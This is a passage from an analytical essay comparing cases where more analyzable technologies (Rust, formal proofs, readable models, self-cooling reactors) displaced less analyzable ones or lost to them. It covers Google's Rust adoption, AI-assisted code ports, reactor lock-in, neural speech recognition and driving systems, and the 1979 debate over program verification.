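where *L* is a flaw's average lifetime, about 2.5 years in Google's simulation. If all the Rust code were two years old, 45% of its flaws would still be hidden, and the true density would be nearly twice the estimate. Even combined with the upper limit of 0.95, this would leave Rust with several hundred times fewer memory errors per line. The correction assumes that flaws in Rust come to light as quickly as flaws in C++, which one case cannot confirm. Vander Stoep also doesn't explain how Google arrived at the figure of 1,000, and teams may have chosen Rust for different kinds of work. The exact ratio is doubtful, but these objections would have to be far larger to explain the whole gap.

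Using Rust also saved Google work. Developers had to roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size, and reviews took about 25% less time. Many of the engineers wrote in both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, but it was not a randomized experiment.

### Changing only the new code

Google did not rewrite most of Android's old code. By the formula above, if a piece of code has 1,000 flaws and developers only fix the ones they find, about 135 will remain after five years, a 7.4-fold drop. Flaw lifetimes from a wider study of open-source software give a 3.4-fold drop. Most of the danger is therefore in new or recently changed code. In Google's simulation, a codebase doubles every six years, and its developers take ten years to move new work to memory-safe languages. The amount of unsafe code still grows, but the number of memory errors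 falls because people remove old flaws faster than they add new ones.

This strategy avoided the main expense at Darlington, which was checking code after it was finished. It requires old and new code to work together, and Google has paid for tools to make that easier. *Rewriting in Rust* (Maćkowski and Grzelak, 2026) reviewed a range of rewrites and also concluded that gradual change is almost always best, since complete rewrites introduce new bugs and some teams abandon them.

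Rust has therefore displaced C and C++ mainly as the choice for new code, and only in some organisations. *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (Botmonster Tech, 2026) reports that Linux, Windows, Android and the version-control program Git are all keeping their C and adding Rust around it. But adoption is speeding up. *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)* (Matsakis, 2026) quotes a statement that Meta's engineers had written twice as much Rust so far that year as in the previous nine years combined.

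### Government advice without enforcement

US agencies have pressed for memory-safe languages since 2022 (Today's General Counsel, *New US Software Security Standards Target Critical Infrastructure Protection*). In December 2023, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners asked software makers to publish "roadmaps" for eliminating memory errors (CISA, 2023). CISA and the FBI went further in *Product Security Bad Practices* (2024), which called it "dangerous" to start new products for critical infrastructure in C or C++ where a memory-safe language was readily available. A January 2025 revision asked makers of existing products for a roadmap by the end of that year. The guidance was explicitly non-binding.

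The deadline passed without enforcement. As of May 2026, CISA had not published a count of who had met it, according to tamnd's design notes for a programming language. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew two memos that had required federal agencies to obtain statements from suppliers about their secure development practices. The new memo, Vought (2026), *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, makes each agency head responsible for deciding what assurance to demand. Agencies may still ask for such statements, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026). The withdrawn memos were separate from CISA's advice on languages, but the government might have used their purchasing rule to enforce that advice.

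### Repairing C++ instead

Many C++ programmers would rather repair the language than leave it. Bjarne Stroustrup, who created C++, proposed "profiles", sets of rules that programmers could opt into and the compiler would enforce. Sean Baxter proposed Safe C++, which would add borrowing rules like Rust's. The committee that maintains the language favoured profiles, but did not include them in the 2026 standard. That standard does define a hardened library that checks list positions while the program runs. It would catch an attempt to read a tenth price from a list of three, but not the use of `first` in the example above, because `first` is a plain memory address. Another proposal, CHERI, changes the processor so that it checks each address against the block of memory it belongs to.

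Companies can also keep the old code and look harder for its errors, now with the help of AI. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared two tools that Google runs on Chrome's JavaScript engine. Over six months, the AI tool found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer found 37, with an overlap of only 25%. In separate experiments, the overlap was about 60%. Either way, each tool missed many flaws that the other could find, and there may be others that neither would find.

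### Rewriting with AI in 2026

Google's strategy of leaving old code alone made sense partly because rewriting it took so much work. Automatic translators had existed for years, but Nitin, Krishna and colleagues (2025) point out in *C2SAFERRUST* that rule-based ones preserve a program's behaviour by using a lot of unsafe Rust, which gives up much of the safety benefit. Language models write more natural Rust but make mistakes. By 2026 they were good enough for engineers to spend most of their effort checking the translations.

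Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes one such rewrite, of giflib, a C library for reading GIF images. 何 (2026) reported the details in *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞*. Google's Gemini model translated about 3,000 lines, and engineers corrected how the translation handled memory, especially where Rust exchanged data with C. They then ran the C and Rust versions on more than 30 million real GIF files to check that the images matched exactly, and fuzzed both versions for six days. Fuzzing exposed two faults in the original C, one of them an out-of-bounds write that an earlier patch had introduced. Google was already running the Rust version when outside researchers reported that flaw. The new library was as fast as the old one. Google also removed the sandboxes that had isolated image decoding from the rest of the system, so security now depends more on the remaining unsafe code being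 correct.

A much larger port involved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. Its 535,496 lines were in Zig, a newer language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes supervising about 64 copies of Claude that translated the code into Rust in 11 days. The model use cost around $165,000 at public prices, or 31 cents a line. Sumner estimated that without Claude the job would have taken three engineers a year, and said the team would never have done it. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun.

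For each piece of code, two further copies of Claude looked for mistakes. The translated program then had to pass Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. The port still introduced 19 faults that the tests missed and the team later fixed. In one case, a line that updated a list of files was inside an `assert`, a statement that checks a condition. Zig ran that line in every build, but Rust drops the equivalent statement from the version users receive, so the feature worked for developers but broke for some users. The port also copied an old mistake that could make the program write past the end of a list. Rust's bounds check made the program crash instead of corrupting memory.

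Liu (2026) objected that no human had read the whole port, and that tests confirm only known behaviour on known paths. Sumner read much of the new code alongside the original, but not all of it. The translation also kept Bun's old structure, and with it a great deal of unsafe code. Bun's AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 unsafe blocks and estimated that safe code could replace about 9,300 of them.

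The think tank IFP has proposed using AI to translate 100 million lines of critical code. At Bun's price per line, running the model would cost about $31 million, a small sum for a government or a large company. But IFP expects human review to be the bottleneck, and most old libraries have fewer tests than Bun. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes Intel's work on testing at scale whether a Rust translation behaves like the C original.

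### Errors that Rust permits

Rust's compiler in effect checks every program against one short specification, which forbids memory errors. Airbus's engineers had to write a contract for each function, but Rust programmers get this specification with the language, which helps explain how the method spread to ordinary software. The specification doesn't cover what a particular program is supposed to do.

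Programs written in a memory-safe language can still have serious security flaws. In October 2025, Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, adopted Rust versions of its basic commands for handling files and processes. A security firm then found 113 issues in them, according to Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils*. *Security audit of rust-coreutils* (Coopersmith, 2026) reports that seven of the 73 issues from the first round were critical. Ubuntu's publisher disclosed 44 vulnerabilities, and corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch* found no memory errors among them, although the C versions had had several in recent years.

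One flaw was in `chmod`, which changes who may use a file. The command has a safeguard against changing every file on the computer at once, but the Rust version applied it only if the user typed `/`, the name of the top folder. `/../` refers to the same folder, so typing that bypassed the safeguard and could make the whole system unusable. In another flaw, the new `kill` command interpreted `-1` differently from the old one, so a user who left out part of the command could end every process visible to them. The C version had handled that case correctly. A rewrite can lose such details even when all its code is memory-safe.

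The largest group of flaws involved timing. A program might delete a file and then create a new one with the same name. Between the two steps, another user could put a link to the system's password file there, and a program with administrator rights would overwrite the password file. Rust's borrowing rules cover only references inside a program, so they don't stop other programs from changing the disk in this way. Because of these flaws, Ubuntu kept the C versions of its copy, move and delete commands in its April 2026 release and switched them to Rust only in October.

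## Cases in which the more analyzable technology lost

Programmers can add Rust to a working system one piece at a time, but an electricity company that orders a nuclear reactor has to choose one design and keep it for decades. Early orders therefore mattered a great deal, and most went to a design whose safety is comparatively hard to calculate.

### How light-water reactors became standard

A light-water reactor uses ordinary water to carry away heat and to slow neutrons. Its fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, at first about 6% of full power, and melts if cooling fails for long. In the standard designs, pumps, valves and operators have to keep the water flowing, so an analyst must estimate how often each fails and in what combinations.

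Light-water reactors dominate the nuclear power market, although many experts considered them inferior to other designs. Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) attributes this largely to a head start. The US Navy chose light water for submarines, which need a compact reactor, and paid for its development. The first full-scale American nuclear power station, which opened at Shippingport in 1957, came out of the naval programme. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete plants at fixed prices, often at a loss, to create a market. Canada was one of the few countries to stay with a different technology, and its Darlington reactors use heavy water.

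Economists say a technology has increasing returns when it improves as more people adopt it. Suppose that a light-water plant is at first worth 10 units to its owner and a gas-cooled plant 12. Each order adds 1 unit to the value of later light-water plants, or 1.5 units to the value of later gas-cooled ones. If the Navy's work counts as four light-water orders, a light-water plant is worth 14 units to the first electricity company, so the company orders one. The next company also chooses light water, which is now worth 15. After ten commercial orders, a light-water plant is worth 24 units and a gas-cooled plant is still worth 12. If all ten companies had ordered gas-cooled plants, the next gas-cooled plant would have been worth 27.

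No company in this example chose badly for itself. To rescue the gas-cooled design at that point, a government would have to subsidise eight orders, with 12 units for the first, 10.5 for the second and so on, for a total of 54. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows mathematically that in such markets chance events can decide the winner, that the winner may be the worse technology, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily displace it.

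The weak point of the argument is its assumption that the gas-cooled design is better. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, accept that early choices constrain later ones. They call the result an avoidable error only if people could have known at the time that another path was better and had a feasible way to take it. It's doubtful that anyone knew this about reactors in the 1960s. Britain and France started with gas-cooled reactors of an older type, and both later ordered light-water ones. Germany's 300-megawatt gas-cooled plant at Hamm closed in 1989 after the equivalent of only 423 days at full power. Lock-in explains why the alternatives were tried so rarely, but it doesn't show how well they would have worked if they had been tried more.

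### Reactors that cool themselves

The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 renewed interest in alternatives to the light-water reactor. Alvin Weinberg had helped invent that reactor, but he now wanted one that would stay safe even if machines and operators failed. Weinberg, Spiewak and colleagues (1984), in *The Second Nuclear Era*, favoured a Swedish design called PIUS and also saw promise in small gas-cooled reactors. PIUS placed the core in a pool of water containing boron, which absorbs neutrons. Only the running pumps kept this water out of the core. If they stopped, the water would flow in, end the reaction and carry off the heat. Nobody had found a sequence of events that would melt the core.

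Weinberg and colleagues asked for a prototype costing about $500 million. But they also concluded that existing reactors were already safe enough, with a chance of a core melt three to six times lower than before the accident. That conclusion left buyers with little reason to pay for a new design.

Manufacturers of light-water reactors meanwhile borrowed the best idea from PIUS and the gas-cooled design, which was to rely on gravity and natural circulation for emergency cooling. The National Research Council's *Nuclear Power* (1992) listed two mid-sized light-water designs that did this. It also reproduced the electricity industry's requirements for new light-water plants, which included "no prototype required". PIUS could not have met that requirement, and nobody built it. A larger version of one of the two mid-sized designs now runs in China and the United States.

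China built a gas-cooled reactor of the newer kind at Shidaowan. Helium carries heat away from fuel balls 6 centimetres across, each containing more than 10,000 coated uranium particles. The core produces little heat for its size, and the particles withstand very high temperatures. According to GRS's *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, an assessment by German reactor safety experts, simple calculations show that the core can lose its remaining heat without help, even if the helium escapes. This makes the design more analyzable, at least for overheating.

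In 2023 engineers tested the claim on each of the plant's two reactors. With the reactor at 80% of full output, they cut the power to the blowers and pumps, and it cooled down by itself. INET, the Tsinghua University institute that ran the tests, called this the first confirmation that commercial-scale inherently safe reactors exist. GRS objected to the phrase "inherently safe" because the tests covered only one kind of accident. Air or water could still get in and corrode the graphite in the core, and water would also speed up the nuclear reaction. The plant has no pressure-tight containment building and relies mainly on the particle coatings to hold radioactive material. The shutdown rods also dropped during the tests, so the tests didn't show that the reactors can shut down without them. In a 2021 report, the Union of Concerned Scientists judged the main alternatives to light-water reactors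 no better than current reactors, and some of them worse.

In November 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued its first construction permit for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years. The permit covers four small reactors at a Dow chemical works in Texas, but Dow has not decided whether to build them, and they would need a separate licence to operate. It was the third permit for an advanced reactor that year, according to the regulator's announcement (NRC, 2026). The fuel's safety should allow an emergency planning zone of 400 metres, compared with 16 kilometres for conventional plants, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). For most of those 60 years, advocates of such designs had a good safety argument, but they lacked customers and operating experience, and the regulator considered the existing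 reactors acceptable.

### Speech recognition and translation

The analyzable side had the head start in language technology and still lost. Around 2010, a speech recogniser had three main parts. An acoustic model scored how well a recording matched each speech sound, a dictionary listed the sounds in each word, and a language model scored how likely a series of words was. The program looked for the words *w* with the highest value of

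P(audio | *w*) × P(*w*)

Suppose the acoustic model gives "I scream" a score of 0.003 and "ice cream" 0.002, while the language model gives them probabilities of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the two numbers gives 0.00000003 for "I scream" and 0.0000002 for "ice cream", so the program writes "ice cream". If that is wrong, an engineer can see that the language model outweighed the acoustic evidence. An engineer could also make the program recognize a new surname by adding a line to the dictionary.

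Neural networks took over speech recognition in two steps. In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft replaced only the acoustic model with a neural network, which cut the share of words transcribed wrongly in recorded telephone conversations by a third. In December 2017 Google researchers reported that a single network, trained to turn sound directly into text, had beaten their best conventional system.

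Phrase-based translation relied on an even more readable component, a table of phrases with their possible translations and a probability for each. When a translation was wrong, an engineer could look up the phrase responsible and the sentences it came from. In September 2016 Google began replacing this system with a neural network, starting with Chinese-to-English translation. Bilingual raters scored translations by both systems and by humans on a scale from 0 to 6.

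| Task | Older system | Neural network | Human translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone speech, 2011 (words wrong) | 27.4% | 18.5% | – |
| Google voice search, 2017 (words wrong) | 6.7% | 5.6% | – |
| Google dictation, 2017 (words wrong) | 5.0% | 4.1% | – |
| English to Spanish, 2016 (rating) | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 |
| Chinese to English, 2016 (rating) | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 |

Google's figure of 60% fewer translation errors is actually the share of the gap between the old system and human translators that the network closed, averaged over several language pairs. The raters also saw isolated, fairly simple sentences, which makes any system that ignores context look better than it is.

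*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) describes where neural systems did worse than the more analyzable phrase-based systems they replaced. With less than half a million words of training text, a neural system scored 1.6 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, and a phrase-based one scored 16.4. The neural system overtook it at about 24 million words. Neural errors on unfamiliar material were also harder to notice. Given the German for "Look around you", a network trained only on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls". A phrase-based system trained only on medical texts produced "Schaue by dich around", an obvious error. Koehn and Knowles also noted that the reasons for a network's word choices are buried in large matrices of numbers.

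The older systems were not fully transparent either, since a computer had fitted their probabilities to data and a phrase table could have millions of entries. But engineers could repair them piece by piece, an advantage that the field's measures of progress left out. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace this to the late 1980s, when American government funders, disappointed with AI, began to judge research by benchmarks. A benchmark measured only how accurately a program performed on example data, not whether anyone could explain the result. The pneumonia researchers had been free to weigh readability against accuracy because patients' lives were at stake, but hardly anyone buying voice search or web translation had a reason to. The modular systems were less accurate, and no gatekeeper valued them for being easier to understand and repair.

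### Driving: from separate modules to one network

The traditional design for a self-driving car also has separate parts. A perception module finds and labels objects, a prediction module estimates where they will go, and a planning module chooses a path. In 2018, an Uber test car with this design killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then labelled her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. At each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Investigators could reconstruct the error because the modules had recorded explicit labels and paths, but the error arose where one module handed its results to the next.

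An end-to-end system avoids such handovers by training one network, or several joined together, to turn camera images into driving. In 2016 Nvidia researchers trained a network of about 250,000 weights to steer from camera images. They counted each human intervention as six seconds and calculated

autonomy = 1 − (6 × interventions) / (driving time in seconds)

"End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars" reported about 98% autonomy for a typical drive in New Jersey. The paper counted each human intervention as six seconds of lost autonomy, so a person took over about once every five minutes.

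Larger networks and far more data made end-to-end driving practical. In early 2024 Tesla gave customers a new version of its driver assistance. According to the release notes, a single network replaced over 300,000 lines of handwritten code for city driving. XPeng and Li Auto in China introduced end-to-end systems the same year, and the British company Wayve had built its business on the idea since 2017.

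The safety evidence for these systems is weak. Tesla reported one crash per 7.44 million miles with its driver assistance in early 2025, compared with a US average of one per 702,000 miles. But drivers use the assistance mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer, and they are supposed to be watching the road, so Tesla's figure reflects the driver and the system together. In October 2025 the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars had run red lights or entered the wrong lane.

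Waymo, which runs taxis without drivers, has better evidence. Its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer injuries to pedestrians. That is still too few miles to show whether the death rate is also lower. Roughly one person dies per 100 million miles driven in America, so by the statistics of failure-free tests, a developer would need about 300 million miles without a death to show a lower rate.

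Waymo has not adopted a pure end-to-end design. In December 2025 it described a system that is trained as a whole but still produces explicit representations of objects and road features. A separate layer uses these to check the planned path. Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz announced a similar compromise in January 2026, in which an end-to-end network runs beside a conventional safety system.

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier to many carmakers, also kept separate modules in 2025, along with a set of safety rules that it had published in 2017. One rule gives the minimum distance to the car ahead:

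*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

The first three terms are the distance the following car covers before it stops, if it travels at speed *v*, accelerates at *a* during a response time ρ and then brakes at *b*. The last term is the distance the car ahead covers if it brakes from speed *u* as hard as it can, at *B*. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the response time is half a second, *a* is 2, *b* is 5 and *B* is 8 metres per second squared. The following car needs 111.4 metres to stop and the car ahead needs 56.3, so the gap must be at least 55 metres.

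Anyone can check that a car obeying this rule will not hit the one in front, provided its sensors measure the distance correctly and the assumed braking holds. The rule does not help predict whether a pedestrian at the kerb is about to step out, or work out how to edge past a delivery van. Engineers working on modular systems tried to write such judgements down, but never managed to specify good driving in city streets. They can specify some things a car must never do, so the analyzable part is still used as a check on the network.

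### The "alchemy" dispute

Researchers argued openly about this trade in December 2017 at the main conference on neural networks, then called NIPS. Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht had won an award for a ten-year-old paper on a simpler and better understood method. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become "alchemy". He acknowledged that alchemists had made real discoveries and that such methods might be good enough for sharing photographs. But developers were now building systems for health care and public debate, and he wanted those to rest on verifiable knowledge.

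In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that in the history of technology "the engineering artifacts have almost always preceded the theoretical understanding". Some of his five examples support this claim better than others.

| Device | Theory that LeCun says came later | What happened |
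|---|---|---|
| Telescope | Optics | Spectacle makers built it by 1608. Johannes Kepler explained it in 1611 and designed a better one |
| Steam engine | Thermodynamics | Thomas Newcomen's engine ran in 1712, over a century before Sadi Carnot's theory of 1824 |
| Aeroplane | Aerodynamics | The Wright brothers flew in 1903 without a full theory of wings, but had measured many small ones in a wind tunnel |
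| Radio | Information theory | Radio came about fifty years earlier, but James Clerk Maxwell's theory had predicted radio waves in the 1860s |
| Computer | Computer science | Alan Turing worked out in 1936 what such machines could compute, before anyone had built an electronic one |

The steam engine fits best, but it is an awkward example because boilers killed thousands of people while their makers were still guessing. For radio and computers, the most important theory came first. In a later VentureBeat article on the same argument, researcher Thomas Gilbert objected that engineering of this kind had historically built on natural science. His claim fits radio well but goes too far for the first telescopes.

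The aeroplane comes closest to what Rahimi was asking for. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he said he wanted "simple experiments and simple theorems" that would let people explain to one another why a method worked, much as the Wrights' measurements did. He denied wanting more mathematics for its own sake. One of his targets was batch normalisation, a popular trick that speeds up training. Its inventors had said that it worked by keeping the inputs to each layer stable. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT tested that explanation with fairly simple experiments and found little support for it, although the trick itself still worked.

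Recht (2017), in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, added that "alchemy" described a way of working that gets practical results and was not meant as an insult. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compared machine learning to cryptography as it was practiced before the field had a theory. That comparison is less comforting than LeCun's, because for centuries code makers trusted ciphers that worked until somebody broke them.

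LeCun's best evidence was more recent. He recalled that researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years in favor of "provable" convex methods, because nobody could guarantee that training would converge. In a convex problem, any low point in the error is the lowest, so a computer that keeps reducing the error will reach the best possible setting. Neural network training might in principle get stuck at a poor setting, though in practice it usually found a good one.

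LeCun compared this choice to looking for lost keys under a street light. Training was guaranteed to find the best setting, but even that setting could be poor at recognising photographs. He probably overstated how much the preference for theory held the field back, since Koch and Peterson attribute the later success of deep learning mainly to large datasets and faster computers, which earlier researchers did not have. Once researchers had both, neural networks quickly overtook conventional methods. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, programs had five guesses at the main object in each photograph. A neural network missed it 15.3% of the time, while the best conventional entry missed it 26.2% of the time.

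## Which conditions the displacements shared

Neural networks overtook better-understood methods of image recognition within a few years, while Airbus took about two decades to replace most of its unit tests with proofs. The table lists these two episodes and fourteen others. The more analyzable option gained ground in the first ten rows and lost ground in the last six.

| What was displaced or passed over | What replaced it | Who decided | Years taken | How complete |
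|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats: owners' word that a boiler was safe | Federal inspection | US Congress | 14 (1838–1852) | Steamboats only |
| X-15: gain found by trial in flight | Gains calculated in advance | NASA and aircraft engineers | No clear start | One research aircraft; limited adaptation flew again in 2022 |
| Refineries: hand-built override logic | Model predictive control | Plant managers | 26 (1973–1999) | Common in refining; simple loops remain underneath |
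| Airliners: hand-written collision rules | Computed table of advice | Aviation authorities and airlines | 18 so far | Barely begun, and optional |
| Darlington: tests as evidence | Mathematical inspection, then a redesign | Nuclear regulator | 13 (1989–2002) | Shutdown systems only |
| Intel: coverage-driven tests | Proof by symbolic simulation | Intel's management | About 14 (1995–2009) | One part of each processor core |
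| Airbus: unit tests | Unit proofs | Airbus, with the authorities' consent | About 21 (1999–2020) | Nearly all C functions in three new products |
| Pneumonia triage: neural network | Readable models | The research team | One project | Rejected before use |
| US lending: neural networks | Scorecards | Congress, regulators and lenders | Continuing | Some lenders use complex models |
| C and C++ | Rust and other memory-safe languages | Google and other firms | 7 so far | New code, in some organisations |
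| Low-pressure steam engines | High-pressure engines | Engine buyers | From 1800 | High pressure took over |
| Gas-cooled and self-cooling reactors | Light-water reactors | US Navy, manufacturers and electricity companies | From the 1950s | Light water dominates |
| Speech recognition in separate parts | Neural networks | Microsoft, Google and others | 6 (2011–2017) | Networks took over |
| Phrase-based translation | Neural translation | Google and others | From 2016 | Networks took over |
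| Self-driving in separate modules | End-to-end networks | Carmakers | 10 so far | Partial; several firms keep separate checks |
| Convex methods for recognising images | Deep networks | Researchers | A few, from 2012 | Networks took over |

Five of the changes to a more analyzable technology have a clear start and end, and these took between 13 and 26 years. Speech recognition changed to a less analyzable technology in six years. None of the first ten changes covers its whole field.

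### What every displacement needed

In the first ten rows, nobody accepted a large loss of performance for a more analyzable technology. The pneumonia project supports this condition best, because the researchers could reject the neural network with almost no loss of accuracy. In most of the last six rows, the analyzable option did the job worse. For example, low-pressure engines lacked power, and raters preferred neural translations. Darlington fits the condition less well, at least on cost, because Ontario Hydro accepted an expensive verification and a long delay for software that behaved almost exactly as before.

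If a substitute counts as adequate simply because people adopted it, the condition is true by definition. This problem doesn't affect the rows for pneumonia models and speech recognisers, because researchers measured their errors separately from the decision to adopt them. It does affect the reactor row, because nobody knows how good gas-cooled plants would have become with as many orders as light-water plants received.

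People also needed to be able to check either a stated property or the model itself. At Intel, proof became routine for arithmetic, where every operation has one right answer, but advanced more slowly elsewhere. A formal specification wasn't always necessary, because the pneumonia researchers and the lenders had none and relied on reading the model. The losing technologies could often be checked in these ways too. A phrase table was readable, and engineers could calculate how a gas-cooled core would lose its heat.

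Steamboats are the best evidence that a gatekeeper matters, because boilers that federal inspectors didn't cover kept exploding. Taken literally, though, every firm meets this condition, because its own management counts as a gatekeeper. The condition is informative only if "gatekeeper" means an outside party that can refuse a technology and asks for analysis. Intel adopted formal proof without such a party.

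A demanding gatekeeper may also fail to bring about a displacement. The US National Security Agency funded research because it wanted proof that its computer systems would never leak data. The verified systems still fell out of favour because of delays and costs, according to *Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks* (2002), a Times Higher Education review of a history of computer proof.

When analysis pays for itself, people can adopt it without a gatekeeper requiring it. This is clearest in refineries, where steadier control made money. Darlington is the clearest exception, because the regulator insisted on a mathematical inspection that saved nobody money. In most of the first ten rows, the people doing the work either stood to save money or had to satisfy an authority. The pneumonia team had neither incentive, but it also gave up very little.

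### What made the change faster

A component with clear boundaries is easier to replace, whether the replacement is more or less analyzable. The work at Darlington stayed manageable because the shutdown systems were separate from the computers that ran the reactor. In speech recognition, Microsoft could replace the acoustic model with a less analyzable neural network in 2011 because the model was a separate part with a defined job.

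The costly Pentium failure sped up Intel's adoption of proof, and the company set up its own proof group soon after the recall. Airbus adopted proof without a comparable disaster, so such a failure can't be a necessary condition.

Failures are also easier to trace in some technologies than in others. Investigators used records from the car's separate modules to explain the fatal Uber crash, and found a fault in the more analyzable design. A single network that made the same mistake would have left less evidence. People may therefore fail to blame hard-to-analyze systems for some of the accidents they cause.

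Google's decision to use memory-safe languages only for new Android code is the best argument for adoption in steps, because it cut memory errors without an enormous rewrite. Intel's experience is an argument against very small steps, since proof saved work there only once it replaced testing for a whole cluster. Each step has to be large enough to remove some of the old work.

### Whether safety was ever enough

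Congress in 1852 and Canada's nuclear regulator in 1989 came closest to forcing a change on safety grounds alone. Even in the Canadian case, at the Darlington nuclear plant, the utility agreed partly because every month without a licence was expensive.

People kept both the high-pressure boiler and the computer but changed how they checked them. None of the sixteen rows contains a device in regular use that people gave up purely for safety and at a higher price.

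In other cases, the argument for switching combined safety with savings or another benefit that buyers wanted. Android's developers rolled back fewer changes in Rust than in C++, and pilots wanted fewer needless collision alerts. Airbus set out to cut the cost of testing without compromising safety.

### How much sixteen cases can establish

Seven conditions, each either present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, and sixteen cases can cover at most an eighth of those combinations. Several conditions also tend to occur together. Aviation and nuclear power both have strong regulators, strict coding rules and small critical programs, so nobody can tell from these rows which of the three was responsible for the outcome. The rows also aren't independent, since speech recognition and translation switched to the same technique within a few years of each other, at some of the same companies.

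Even a random sample of this size would not help much. If ten displacements picked at random all shared some condition, the condition could still be missing from about a quarter of all displacements, because ten random cases would then all share it about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). These cases were not picked at random, and anyone who judges whether a substitute was "similar" already knows which technology won, which may bias the judgment.

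One counterexample is enough to show that a condition is unnecessary, however the cases were selected. Intel adopted proof without a regulator, so displacement does not require one. Airbus shows that it does not require a disaster either. The claim that every displacement needs an adequate substitute is less secure, because its only support is that none of these cases contradicts it.

### The 1979 argument against program proofs

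At Darlington, Intel and Airbus, proofs took over work that tests had done. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that this could not work. They wrote that mathematicians believe a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to others, simplified it and used the result, not because somebody has written the proof down. In one of their examples, an American and a Japanese group had proved contradictory results about the same object, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's proof. Opinion shifted towards the American result only when a third group produced another proof supporting it.

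Program proofs could not go through this process, De Millo and colleagues argued, because they are long, shallow and dull, and nobody would ever read one. They added several practical objections:

- Real specifications are huge and keep changing. The payroll of the French national railway used more than 3,000 pay rates.
- A proof might not carry over to a program that differed by a single line.
- The step from what people want to a formal specification is informal, so no proof can cover it.
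- A proof is worth something only if the specification and the program have separate origins.
- Designers who trust a proof may leave out safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a language meant for verified programs, made no special provision for handling errors because they expected none.

"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" argued that even an automatic checker would be useless, because a real program would always contain some fault and "the message will never read 'VERIFIED.'"

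That prediction failed. Airbus's tools have verified thousands of functions, and hardly anyone reads the proofs. In *Program Verification*, Vardi reconciles this with the idea that belief is social. Modern proof assistants check every step with a small logical core, so people need to examine and debate only the core, not each proof.

*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, contrasts the 1979 prediction with CompCert, Xavier Leroy's C compiler, which Airbus later adopted. Testers ran randomly generated programs through several compilers and found faults in all of them. They spent about six years of processor time on CompCert and, by early 2011, could no longer make its development version produce wrong code. A reader quoted this result in a comment on *A Polemical Overreach* (2019), in which Lipton, one of the three critics, looked back on the 1979 paper with mixed feelings.

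The practical objections to formal verification have held up better. Darlington's regulator allowed no changes to the first verified program, because any change might have required repeating the whole proof. Intel's proofs missed one bug because the circuit and the specification shared an outdated rule. The critics had described this lack of independence between a design and its specification. Lipton still asks who proves that the specification is correct.

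The critics were also right that cost would matter more than the appeal of proof. Vardi calls the amount of verification a business decision. In his account, chip makers adopted model checking, which automatically checks chosen properties of a design, because it promised less than a full proof and cost less. Tony Hoare, who helped found program verification, conceded in 1995 that the world did not suffer much from the problems his research was meant to solve. Most unproved software worked tolerably well. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie named this puzzle the "Hoare Paradox", according to Haigh's *Assembling A Prehistory for Formal Methods*.

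Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who answered the critics in 1979, thought they had set up a false choice. He later wrote in a note on his *Letter to the Editor* that they had compared sensible engineering that ignored verification with a version of verification that only its most naive supporters believed in. The later cases support his view, since Intel and Airbus proved what they could specify and kept testing the rest.

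### Who decides what counts as a proof

MacKenzie's *Proof and the computer* (1996) distinguishes two ideas of proof. Logicians mean a chain of steps that each follow a fixed rule, which a machine can check, while most mathematicians mean an argument rigorous enough to convince other experts. People may not notice the difference until someone sells a product as "proved". MacKenzie's *Mechanizing Proof* (2001) gives the history of how specialists came to accept computer proofs.

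This happened with VIPER, a microprocessor that Britain's Ministry of Defence developed for uses where a failure could kill. *The fangs of the VIPER* (MacKenzie, 1991) describes it as the first commercially available microprocessor whose design was claimed to be proved correct. Avra Cohn, who had worked on the proof at Cambridge, warned in 1988 that the claims were misleading and that treating them as a guarantee against design failure could be catastrophic. A report for NASA then concluded that nobody had formally verified the chip. Computer-checked proofs connected some levels of the design, but not all the way from the specification to the logic gates.

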